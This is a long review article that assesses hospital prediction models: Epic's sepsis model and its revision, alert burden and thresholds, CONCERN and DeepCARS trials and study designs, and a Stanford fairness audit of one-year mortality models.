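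Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The reduction could reflect other changes in care.

Part of the dispute was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone are too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. On this view, both AUCs could be correct because they measured performance on different tasks.

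### When a prediction counts as early

Kamran and colleagues tested how much the result depends on timing. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and calculated the same measures three times, each time excluding scores after a different point. The strictest version excluded scores after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, defined as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

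| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, a clinician had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria, so the model was often predicting something that staff already suspected. However, the strictest version may underrate the model, because a doctor can order a lactate test without having recognised sepsis, and an alert shortly afterwards could still be useful. Stopping early also leaves the model with less data.

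Results from other hospitals varied widely. Patel and colleagues list AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for nine hospitals in a 2023 study. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. Patel and colleagues' pooled AUC for the original model is 0.65. That figure includes two Michigan studies from overlapping periods, but most of the patients came from the nine hospitals.

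Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston in 2023. There a pop-up appeared when a doctor or nurse opened the chart of a patient with a score of at least 6. In half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after onset, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Only 7.6% of alerts preceded sepsis within six hours. The reported sensitivity for that period, 14.7%, leaves out 1,703 sepsis patients whose alerts came at other times, and including them would lower it to about 10%. (The paper also gives two incompatible counts of timely alerts, 550 and 1,126.)

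### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, work on it had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out. The new version replaces the single formula with a combination of many small decision trees. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

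Epic also changed the label to Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. The company said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. Sepsis-3 appeared in 2016, two years before that model's release, though the company's statement may be true of the early development.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it to their own patients. AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported. The new version outperformed the old one on the same patients at every site, including when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

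Most alerts were still false. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases, and PPV then ranged from 13% to 26%. That threshold was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's setting. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. In Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases, and if none of them had a usable alert, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

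In most of these studies, an alert can affect the sepsis label used to judge it. A patient counts as a Sepsis-3 case only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help make the patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, so a large effect is unlikely. Running the model in silent mode avoids the problem.

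*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compares one set of the model's scores with three definitions of sepsis, using 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. There were 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, with an AUC of 0.89; 3,881 under a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with an AUC of 0.85; and 2,366 under a definition based on a Medicare quality measure, with an AUC of 0.94. Although the AUC was highest under the Medicare definition, the balance of PPV and sensitivity was better under Sepsis-3, partly because more than twice as many patients meet that definition. Excluding scores after the first lactate order lowered the AUC under Sepsis-3 to 0.75.

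### How many patients staff must evaluate to find one case

The number of patients to evaluate for each true case is 1 divided by the PPV. It depends heavily on how soon sepsis has to follow the alert. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, showed this with 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, where the revised model ran in silent mode without local training. The table combines their results with those of the other studies:

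| Model and place | Threshold | Each patient counted once | Sepsis must follow within hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan | 6 | 8 | 109 (4 hours) |
| Original, Houston | 6 | 3, including alerts after onset | 13 (6 hours) |
| Revised, four health systems | 14 to 37 | 4 to 8 | 24 to 69 (4 hours) |
| Revised, Mass General Brigham | 9 | 9 | |
| Revised, Tufts | 25 | 7 | 25 (8 hours) |

Healthcare Innovation reports that clinicians at Michigan would need to evaluate 15 patients to find one with sepsis if each patient set off only one alert, whereas the positive predictive value (PPV) of 12% implies about eight. The higher figure may count only sepsis cases that began within a limited time of that alert.

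The figure of 109 refers to evaluations, many of which would be of the same patients. A patient whose score stays above the threshold for a day produces 96 high scores. If sepsis begins on the third day, nearly all of those scores count as false positives under a four-hour limit, even though the patient did develop sepsis. A hospital that wants a list of patients to watch can reasonably use the lower numbers, but if nurses are expected to drop other work at each alert because sepsis is imminent, the higher numbers describe their experience better.

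Tuttle and colleagues found a similar gap in the AUC, which was 0.86 with one score per patient but 0.62 with hourly scores. The per-patient method takes the highest score before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. Stays without sepsis were usually much shorter, so there was less time for a false alert.

In 10,000 encounters, the threshold of 9 at Mass General Brigham would produce about 1,870 false alerts and miss about 50 sepsis cases. The threshold of 25 at Tufts would produce about 1,200 false alerts and miss about 125 cases. This is a rough comparison of the thresholds because the hospitals differ and only Mass General Brigham had trained the model locally.

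### Override rates and response times

The largest count of ignored alerts comes from a different tool, the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of the score at two Duke University hospitals. The score generated 175,357 alerts, and nurses ignored 86% of them. Some patients set off more than 100 in a day. Transfers to intensive care and deaths did not fall significantly. Other studies in the review found override rates between 49% and 96%.

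COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, was at the other extreme, with 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. Staff acknowledged nearly all of them promptly and usually accepted them. The lower number of alerts may explain only part of the difference in acceptance, because COMPOSER also differed in its model and design. CAP Today, a laboratory magazine, reports that one hospital tracked responses to its sepsis alerts and estimated that staff acted on 50% to 60% of them within 30 minutes.

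Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) responded to nurses' complaints by counting the Epic model's alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). Amusa and colleagues cite a 43% rise in sepsis alerts in that period and a temporary shutdown of the model. A sudden rise like this would be a good opportunity to measure alert fatigue if someone also recorded how staff responded.

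### Fatigue or reasonable dismissal

At Tufts, 85.5% of the patients above the threshold did not develop sepsis, so a doctor could have dismissed 85% of the alerts and been right every time. It may also be reasonable to dismiss a correct alert. In Michigan, about 660 of the 843 sepsis patients whom the original model flagged received antibiotics in time, and for many of them, staff may have learned nothing new from the alert.

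Fatigue would change how people respond to alerts of the same quality. A hospital could record, for each alert, the score, whether it was a repeat, how many alerts the nurse had already had that shift, and whether the patient turned out to have sepsis. If nurses dismiss a larger share of correct alerts late in a run than early in one, fatigue is a likely cause. If they keep responding to correct alerts and dismiss only false ones, the override rate mainly reflects the model's low PPV.

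Busy shifts complicate the comparison because nurses have more alerts but also sicker patients and less time. Randomly withholding some repeat alerts would address this problem, but none of the validations of the Epic model did so. The validations at Mass General Brigham and Tufts could not measure how staff responded, because staff never saw the scores.

### Higher thresholds and tiered alerts

Raising the alert threshold can delay correct alerts as well as miss more cases, since a worsening patient's score usually passes 6 before it passes 8. A 2023 study of the original model in five hospitals found both effects. TechTarget reports that thresholds of 8 to 10 had better specificity but missed a larger share of cases. The PcMED Project's *How Does a New Sepsis Prediction Model Compare* reports that at a threshold of 8, the median alert came 68 minutes after the study's reference time, compared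 with 7 minutes for an older set of simple criteria. Epic replied in Becker's Hospital Review that its model was the most accurate of the tools tested, which does not address the timing of alerts.

A single threshold also spreads the alert burden unevenly across age groups. Among patients without sepsis at Tufts, 32% of those over 69 had an alert, compared with under 1% of those younger than 34. A ward for older people would therefore get far more false alerts than the hospital average.

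Tiered alerts use more than one threshold, for example a silent list for moderate scores and a pop-up for very high ones. In its 2021 reply, Epic implied a similar design, with a low threshold for a specialist team and a higher one for ward staff. Ostermayer and colleagues recommend testing different thresholds for nurses and doctors. Tiering suits the yields reported above, because one in four to one in eight is reasonable for a watch list but too low for repeated interruptions. None of the studies of the Epic model compared a tiered design with a single threshold.

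### Routing alerts to a dedicated team

At Duke, a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch sends its results to rapid response nurses, who monitor a dashboard of high-risk patients. Amusa and colleagues report that the hospital doubled its compliance with a set of sepsis tests and treatments due within three hours. In a surgical intensive care unit elsewhere, the time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 to 1.6 hours after the introduction of an alert that summoned a doctor, a pharmacist and the charge nurse to the bedside. Both results are before-and-after comparisons, and both hospitals also changed how staff worked together, which might have helped without any model.

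A dedicated team does not make the alerts more accurate, so it still has to assess the false ones. The figures from Wong and colleagues imply that the revised model, when set to catch 60% of eligible cases, would newly flag about 50 patients a day in Michigan and 14 at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. If each assessment took ten minutes, Michigan would need over eight hours of nursing time a day to find six or seven cases. A large hospital may have the staff for this, and it would spare the ward nurses most of the interruptions, but a small hospital might have nobody to assess the alerts at night.

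### Suppressing repeated alerts

A hospital can also silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours and found far fewer alerts in total, but PPV remained low. An intensive care unit in Bern uses its own suppression rule.

Tuttle and colleagues found a more serious drawback. In their simulation, eight hours of silence reduced the hour-by-hour AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. A patient might set off a false alert on arrival and then develop sepsis while the system was silent. But the simulation could not account for what staff learned from the first alert. A nurse who had examined the patient then might have kept a closer watch on him. A rule that ended the silence early when the score rose well above its earlier level might avoid some of the harm, but it would produce more alerts.

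### Use in 2025 and 2026

Other sepsis prediction systems also have a high alert burden. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, gives PPVs of about 27% for TREWS, a rival system, and 32% to 36% for an early pilot of a COMPOSER version that uses a language model. These are higher than most of the Epic figures, though the studies differ in their patients and time limits. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reported in May 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared a sepsis device from Bayesian Health. It also reported that the original Epic model had sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

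The revised model is clearly more accurate, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether it saves lives, and they call for research on mortality. Researchers have measured patient outcomes for other early warning systems, such as CONCERN and DeepCARS. Hospitals have also been slow to replace the old version. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 healthcare organisations were using the old version in May 2025 and 78 were using the new one. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

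## CONCERN and DeepCARS, two early warning systems tested on patient outcomes

CONCERN and DeepCARS are among the few early warning systems that researchers have tested for an effect on deaths or cardiac arrests. CONCERN, from a team led by Columbia University, looks for signs of worry in how nurses keep records. DeepCARS, a product of the South Korean company VUNO, predicts cardiac arrest from the vital signs of patients on general wards. The evidence for CONCERN is stronger because it comes from a randomised trial. The published studies of DeepCARS are not randomised, and VUNO staff co-wrote the three main ones.

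### What CONCERN picks up from nurses' records

Nurses often use intuition rather than routine measurements to recognise that a patient is getting worse, as Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) explain in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*. The patient may look paler or seem slightly confused. A worried nurse checks the patient more often and may add a comment to the record. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, colleagues rarely read these comments, and electronic records have no good equivalent of the coloured sheet that a nurse could put at the front of a paper chart.

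CONCERN uses machine learning and language processing to find such patterns, including how often and when nurses assess a patient. It calculates a new risk score every hour and shows it to doctors and nurses. If a nurse takes a patient's pulse three times in two hours instead of once, the score may rise even if every reading is normal.

Like the original Epic sepsis model, CONCERN depends partly on what staff already suspect, but it can alert a doctor who does not yet share a nurse's suspicion. It may work less well on short-staffed wards, because nurses there may not have time for the extra checks that the model detects.

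### The CONCERN trial

The CONCERN trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that researchers randomly allocated whole hospital units to use the system or not. It included 74 units in two US health systems and about 60,000 admissions over a year. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 admissions.

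The ratio of these death rates is 0.58. If the two groups were about equal in size, and every admission were independent, a rough 95% confidence interval would be 0.48 to 0.70. But patients on one unit share staff and routines, so their outcomes are correlated, which increases the variance by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of admissions per unit (about 810 here) and *ρ* is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.001, the interval widens to about 0.45 to 0.75. With 0.01 it would be 0.32 to 1.03, which includes no effect, though that would be a high correlation for such a rare outcome. The trial's own analysis found a statistically significant difference. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* puts the reduction in the risk of death at over 35%, somewhat less than the 42% that the raw rates imply.

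The effect on length of stay was smaller than early reports suggested. Amusa and colleagues cite an 11.2% reduction from the trial's preprint, and Columbia announced that stays were more than half a day shorter. The researchers published a correction in 2026. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected ratio as 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 0.99), which would shorten a five-day stay by about five hours.

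Columbia also reports a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, but this result deserves less weight because sepsis was not one of the outcomes the researchers set out to improve. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists those outcomes as deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, readmissions within 30 days and unanticipated transfers to intensive care.

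### More transfers to intensive care

The researchers had hoped to reduce transfers to intensive care, but patients in the CONCERN units were about 25% more likely to be transferred. Yin and colleagues point out that a transfer can mean either that a patient has deteriorated or that staff have acted in time. Since deaths fell, the second explanation is more plausible. But this interpretation came after the result, and the trial would also have counted as a success if both transfers and deaths had fallen.

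Intensive care beds are scarce, and Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for the website JournalFeed, advises hospitals to increase their capacity before adopting such a system. If CONCERN prevents deaths through earlier transfer to intensive care, a hospital whose unit is usually full might benefit little from its alerts, though the trial did not test this.

It is also uncertain how well the result would carry over to other hospitals. The CONCERN trial took place largely where the system had been developed, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, the protocol for a randomised trial of DeepCARS called VITAL-MD. VUNO employees co-wrote the protocol and have an interest in the comparison, but the point is fair, because record-keeping habits probably differ more between hospitals than the meaning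 of a fast pulse does.

### How accurately DeepCARS predicts

DeepCARS calculates a score from 0 to 100 whenever a nurse records a patient's blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature. A higher score means a higher risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours. The model also uses the patient's age and the times of the measurements. These times show how closely staff are watching the patient, so DeepCARS uses some of the same information as CONCERN.

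Cho, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system*, followed 55,083 patients at four Korean teaching hospitals for three months. VUNO is the first affiliation on the paper. DeepCARS ran alongside two conventional scores, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and the similar Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The researchers tested how well each predicted a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours:

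| | DeepCARS | NEWS | MEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Alerts that led staff to act | 21.6% | 10.3% | 15.8% |
| Events flagged at least 15 hours ahead | 38.7% | 26.5% | 25.2% |

At the same sensitivity, DeepCARS produced less than a third as many alerts as NEWS and about half as many as MEWS. This reduction is useful for rapid response teams, the critical care staff who respond when ward patients deteriorate.

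However, only about 50 of the roughly 400 events were cardiac arrests. The rest were transfers to intensive care, and the rapid response teams who helped to decide on transfers could see the alerts. An alert that prompted a transfer would count as a correct prediction. This does not obviously favour DeepCARS, because the teams saw the alerts from all the scores, but the AUC is weak evidence of how well DeepCARS predicts cardiac arrest alone. The study did not examine whether the alerts prevented any arrests.

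### A trial that grouped patients by how staff responded

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-year trial at Inha University Hospital in 2023. At least two of the authors have VUNO email addresses. Of 35,627 admissions, 2,906 had an alert. The researchers put patients in the "guided" group if staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours of the first alert, and in the "usual care" group if staff did not.

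Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the guided group (about 15 arrests) and 2.07% of the usual care group (about 31). The adjusted risk ratio was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.88) for cardiac arrest and 0.65 (0.32 to 0.98) for death in hospital.

Patients in both groups had alerts, and the trial compared those whose doctors responded with those whose doctors did not, so it does not show what would have happened without DeepCARS. The rapid response team worked only from 07:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, so a patient with an alert on a Saturday night may have been less likely to get a response and also had fewer staff nearby. The researchers adjusted for the weekday of admission but not for the time of the alert. However, the patients whose doctors responded had worse scores at the time of the alert, which should have made their results look worse.

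The pattern was the opposite at a hospital in Busan, where DeepCARS texts the patient's doctor and the nurses' station. Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*, studied 830 patients with alerts during a national shortage of doctors. Among those who received an active response, 38.2% died, compared with 1.8% of those whom doctors only observed. (The abstract gives 34.8% and 9.7%, also a large difference.) An active response could be a consultation, a transfer to intensive care or a formal decision to forgo life-sustaining treatment, so doctors were often responding because they expected the patient to die.

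This does not show that responding to alerts kills patients, because doctors chose whom to respond to. The favourable result at Inha has the same weakness. The Inha study also excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders. If this included orders written after an alert, the exclusion would have removed from the guided group some dying patients whose doctors had responded by advising against resuscitation.

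The researchers registered the trial in November 2024, almost 11 months after it ended. Later papers by VUNO employees nevertheless cite the trial's 35% reduction in deaths as evidence that DeepCARS works. CONCERN's figure is similar by coincidence and comes from a study with a much stronger design.

### Three hospitals without a rapid response team

The best evidence so far on the effect of introducing DeepCARS comes from three smaller Korean hospitals that could not afford a rapid response team. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, compared 70,933 admissions from before the system's introduction with 93,828 from after it. The hospitals started using it at different times and hired no extra staff. DeepCARS showed alerts next to the vital signs in the patient's record, and staff were not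 required to respond to them.

After adjustment for age, illness and other factors, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% less frequent (rate ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.96) and deaths in hospital were 15% less frequent (0.85, 0.79 to 0.90).

Among patients who had an arrest, however, the proportion who died or had severe brain damage rose from 63 of 102 (62%) before DeepCARS was introduced to 85 of 108 (79%) afterwards. These outcomes stayed at about 0.9 per 1,000 admissions, so the whole reduction was in arrests that patients survived in good condition. The researchers suggest that DeepCARS prevented the more reversible arrests. That is possible, but preventing arrests would then explain little of the fall in deaths.

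The researchers also checked whether arrests had fallen only because doctors wrote more do-not-resuscitate orders. Among patients without such an order on admission, deaths after attempted resuscitation did not differ significantly (rate ratio 0.94, 0.76 to 1.15), so this analysis does not settle the question.

Four authors are VUNO employees. According to the paper's disclosure, they worked only on implementation and data quality, and VUNO had no role in the design, interpretation or writing. But the contributions section lists three of the four as drafting the paper, and one of those three as also doing the formal analysis.

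### How before-and-after comparisons mislead

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a new system from the effects of changes in treatments, staffing and the mix of patients. In *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) made this objection to most earlier research on warning scores. It also applies to a later study by Amusa and colleagues, who report 17% fewer sepsis deaths after a San Diego hospital introduced the COMPOSER alert. They compared 705 days before its introduction with 145 days after, and the earlier period began in January 2021, so it included several waves of COVID-19.

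If hospitals adopt a system on different dates, researchers can separate its effect from a shared trend:

$$\log(\text{rate}_{ht}) = \alpha_h + \gamma_t + \beta X_{ht}$$

Here *α* is the usual level in hospital *h*, *γ* is the trend common to all hospitals at time *t*, *X* changes from 0 to 1 when the hospital starts using the system, and *β* is the effect of the system. Kim, Yoo and colleagues adjusted for season but left out the calendar year, because there was only a short period when some of their hospitals had DeepCARS and others did not. *β* therefore includes any improvement across all three hospitals. The national shortage of doctors in 2024 also overlapped almost entirely with the later period at one hospital.

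In a further analysis, the researchers matched patients from the same hospital and calendar year. The reduction in deaths remained (risk ratio 0.71, 0.57 to 0.89), but the result for arrests was too imprecise to be useful (0.73, 0.40 to 1.32).

Another solution is to follow wards that never get the system and subtract their change over the same period. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a Canadian study of this kind, in which general medicine wards used a warning system called CHARTwatch and specialist wards did not. The main designs compare as follows:

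| Design | Example | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective cohort | DeepCARS in four hospitals | Accuracy and number of alerts | Cannot show a benefit to patients |
| Groups formed by staff response | DeepCARS at Inha | How patients fared with and without a response | Staff choose whom to respond to |
| Before and after | COMPOSER | Whether outcomes changed | Other changes in the same period |
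| Before and after, with a comparison group | CHARTwatch | Whether outcomes changed more than elsewhere | The groups may have had different trends anyway |
| Staggered introduction | DeepCARS in three smaller hospitals | Whether outcomes changed at several starting dates | Shared trends, unless the analysis removes them |
| Staggered introduction in random order | VITAL-MD | Effect of introducing the system | Depends on modelling time correctly |
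| Randomised units | CONCERN | Effect of introducing the system | Cannot separate the software from training and routines |
| Randomised patients or calls | The Copenhagen trial, which found no significant benefit | Effect of showing an alert | Staff may apply what they learn from alerts to everyone |

Randomisation can also fail in practice. CoMET, a US trial of a display that showed patients' changing risk, found no benefit. Yin and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias because staff tended to move the sickest patients to beds with the display switched on, which would make the system look worse than it was.

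Yin and colleagues also pooled randomised trials of predictive systems outside intensive care. The odds ratio for death was 1.22, with a 95% credible interval from 0.61 to 2.31, so these systems could reduce or increase deaths. The estimate leaves out CONCERN, whose trial included intensive care units and did not report results for the other units separately.

### The randomised trial of DeepCARS

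The VITAL-MD trial should settle some of these questions. Four Korean teaching hospitals switched to DeepCARS in random order between April 2025 and March 2026, and Kim, Kim and colleagues expect results in 2027. In the months before each switch, DeepCARS ran in silent mode, so the researchers can compare high-risk patients whose alerts staff saw with similar patients whose alerts were hidden. VUNO hosts the database, but its employees cannot see the outcomes until the data are final, and independent statisticians analyze them.

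VITAL-MD may be too small. The researchers planned for 7,002 high-risk patients, assuming that 6.7% would have a cardiac arrest without DeepCARS and 4.0% with it. At Inha, only 2.07% of the usual care group had one. At that rate, detecting the same 40% reduction would take more than three times as many patients. VITAL-MD does not exclude patients with do-not-resuscitate orders and uses its own alert thresholds, so its cardiac arrest rate may well be different. The trial has only four hospitals, so it will also be hard to estimate how much the effect varies between them.

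### Possible reasons for the better results

CONCERN, and perhaps DeepCARS, may have done better than other systems because of when the alert came, who received it, a defined response or the presence of a rapid response team. No trial of either system has tested any of these explanations separately. Randomised trials have tested response teams, but not with CONCERN or DeepCARS.

CONCERN warns earlier than DeepCARS. Columbia reports that it detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods, while DeepCARS predicts only a day ahead, and nurses on general wards usually take vital signs three or four times a day. At Inha, arrests and deaths were ten times as common when staff responded after 20 to 24 hours as when they responded within four hours, but again the staff decided whom to see first. In the three smaller hospitals, patients with alerts got critical care 16 hours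 sooner and new antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner than before, but neither difference was statistically significant.

It is less clear whether it matters who receives the alert. CONCERN shows its score to the whole team, while the Busan hospital sends a message to a particular doctor. The smaller Korean hospitals only displayed the alert, much as CoMET did, yet their patients' outcomes improved. Kim, Yoo and colleagues attribute CoMET's failure partly to its lower accuracy, with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.73 in development, and partly to the way hospitals introduced it and to the pandemic.

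None of the DeepCARS studies required a defined response to alerts, although having one seems an obvious advantage. Park and colleagues describe a large US programme in which nurses at a remote centre reviewed the alerts, and deaths fell. The programme also added staff, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the software. A trial could give every ward the same alerts and randomise only whether staff must examine the patient within a set time, for example 30 minutes.

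The evidence for rapid response teams is weaker than their popularity suggests. Kim, Kim and colleagues cite a Cochrane review which found that combining conventional warning scores with such teams may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths. Yin and colleagues pooled three trials of response systems and found no clear effect on arrests (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.14). If DeepCARS caused the improvement in the three smaller hospitals, a team is not essential. VITAL-MD cannot test whether a team is needed, because all four of its hospitals have one.

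## A Stanford fairness audit of models for advance care planning

A system can perform well on average but badly for one group of patients. A fairness audit looks for such groups by comparing performance across characteristics such as sex, age and ethnicity. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, describe an audit of two models at Stanford's academic medical centre. Both models estimate which patients are likely to die within a year. The largest gap between ethnic groups was for patients recorded as Hispanic, but there were too few of them to establish its size.

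### What the models are for

In advance care planning, clinicians talk with seriously ill patients about the care they would want near the end of life. Lu and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Californians said they would prefer to die at home, but only 30% of deaths in 2009 happened at home. In 2018, Stanford began a programme to improve these conversations. The models flag patients with a high estimated risk of death so that staff know whom to talk to first.

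Wrongly flagging a patient for advance care planning does less harm than a false sepsis alert, because nobody has to drop other work and the only effect may be that the conversation happens early. A patient the model misses may get treatment she would have refused, so sensitivity matters, though several Stanford clinicians considered PPV the most important measure.

Epic's End-of-Life Index is a logistic regression with 46 inputs, including age, insurance status, diagnoses and laboratory results, and it runs for every adult patient. Stanford's own model combines many decision trees and has 13,189 inputs, including orders for tests and procedures. It runs only for hospitalized patients, and staff on the general wards were already using it. Neither model uses race or ethnicity as an input.

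### Doctors' expectations as the label

The researchers asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care, and counted "no" as a positive case. Waiting to see which patients died would have delayed the audit by a year or more. Seventy clinicians answered in primary care and 18 on the general wards, with chocolates as an incentive. In oncology, two doctors who were co-authors of the paper answered for all their patients.

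| Setting | Model and threshold | Patients | Cases, according to clinicians | Flagged | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | Epic, 15% | 338 | 20% | 9% | 37% | 83% |
| Oncology ward | Epic, 45% | 150 | 70% | 21% | 27% | 88% |
| Oncology ward | Stanford, 25% | 114 | 69% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| General wards | Epic, 45% | 305 | 44% | 11% | 20% | 76% |
| General wards | Stanford, 25% | 225 | 44% | 38% | 69% | 80% |

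The PPVs look excellent compared with those of sepsis models, mainly because cases were so common. Flagging every patient on the oncology ward would have given a PPV of 70%.

The label is also a weak proxy for actual death. In a review of 16 studies, the surprise question's sensitivity for actual deaths ranged from 12% to 93%. A doctor can truthfully say that a death would not surprise her when the patient's risk is only 20%. On the general wards, clinicians gave this answer for 44% of patients, but only 24% of an earlier Stanford cohort had died within a year. This may largely explain why the models seemed to underestimate risk, with 1.5 to 4.1 times as many cases as they predicted. The ratio was highest in primary care, where the clinicians' answers covered two years and the model's prediction only one.

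Clinicians could also see the Stanford model's flag, and one oncologist sometimes looked at it before answering, which favours that model. More fundamentally, the audit treats the clinician as correct. If a model flags a patient whose doctor has overlooked the danger, the audit counts the flag as false, although such flags may be the most useful.

### The gap on the oncology ward

The Epic model flagged 28 of the 105 oncology cases (27%), but only 2 of the 22 cases among patients whose records gave their ethnicity as Hispanic or Latino and their race as "Other". It flagged 2 of the 9 women in this group and none of the 13 men.

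Lu and colleagues call these differences statistically significant. They calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the observed results. Because the model missed all 13 cases among the men, every resample also had a sensitivity of 0%, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. They acknowledge this problem and recommend exact methods for small groups. An exact 95% interval is 0% to 25% for the men and 1% to 29% for the whole group, and the second interval includes the model's overall sensitivity. The audit also counted some patients again when they returned to hospital, so the 13 cases may represent fewer than 13 men.

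According to the abstract, both models had lower sensitivity for these men. For the Stanford model, the evidence is two missed cases on the general wards. The evidence against the Epic model is stronger because it missed all 17 such cases across the three settings.

Either the model underestimated these patients' risk or the doctors overestimated it. Lu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because the oncologists classed similar shares of Hispanic patients (73%) and all patients (70%) as cases. But on the general wards the shares were 18% of Hispanic patients and 44% of all patients, so the labels were less consistent than the oncology figures suggest.

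Age could also explain part of the gap. The Epic model uses age as an input, and it flagged none of the 11 oncology cases aged 21 to 40. In primary care it flagged 2 of 25 cases aged 61 to 80, compared with 13 of 16 over 90. If the Hispanic patients in oncology were younger than the others, the model may have missed them for that reason. The researchers did not compare patients of the same age.

### What the audit cost

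The audit took 145 hours of staff time in primary care, 88 in oncology and 111 on the general wards, about 344 in total. The abstract's figure of 115 hours is the average per setting. Analysing the data took the most time. Clinicians spent only about seven hours per setting answering the surprise question, and organising the chocolates took 24 hours where the researchers used them. Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take about 75 hours per setting because they could reuse their code. The work was spread over eight to ten months.

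Everyone who responded to a survey after the audit said that results by group would affect the decision to use a model. However, the ten responses appear to have come from nine people, all co-authors of the paper. Lu and colleagues do not report what any of the three services then decided.

### Three measures of fairness and why they conflict

Six of the ten responses described a fair model as one that performs similarly across groups. But similar performance can mean several things:

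- **Equal sensitivity:** the model flags the same share of true cases in every group.
- **Equal PPV:** a flag is equally likely to be correct in every group.
- **Calibration within groups:** the model's predicted risks match the event rates in every group.

Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 50% or 10%, and flags those at 50%. Both risks are exactly right in two groups of 1,000 patients, but more patients in group A are at high risk:

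| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 50% risk, flagged | 500 | 100 |
| Patients at 10% risk, not flagged | 500 | 900 |
| Patients who have the event | 300 | 140 |
| PPV | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 83% (250 of 300) | 36% (50 of 140) |
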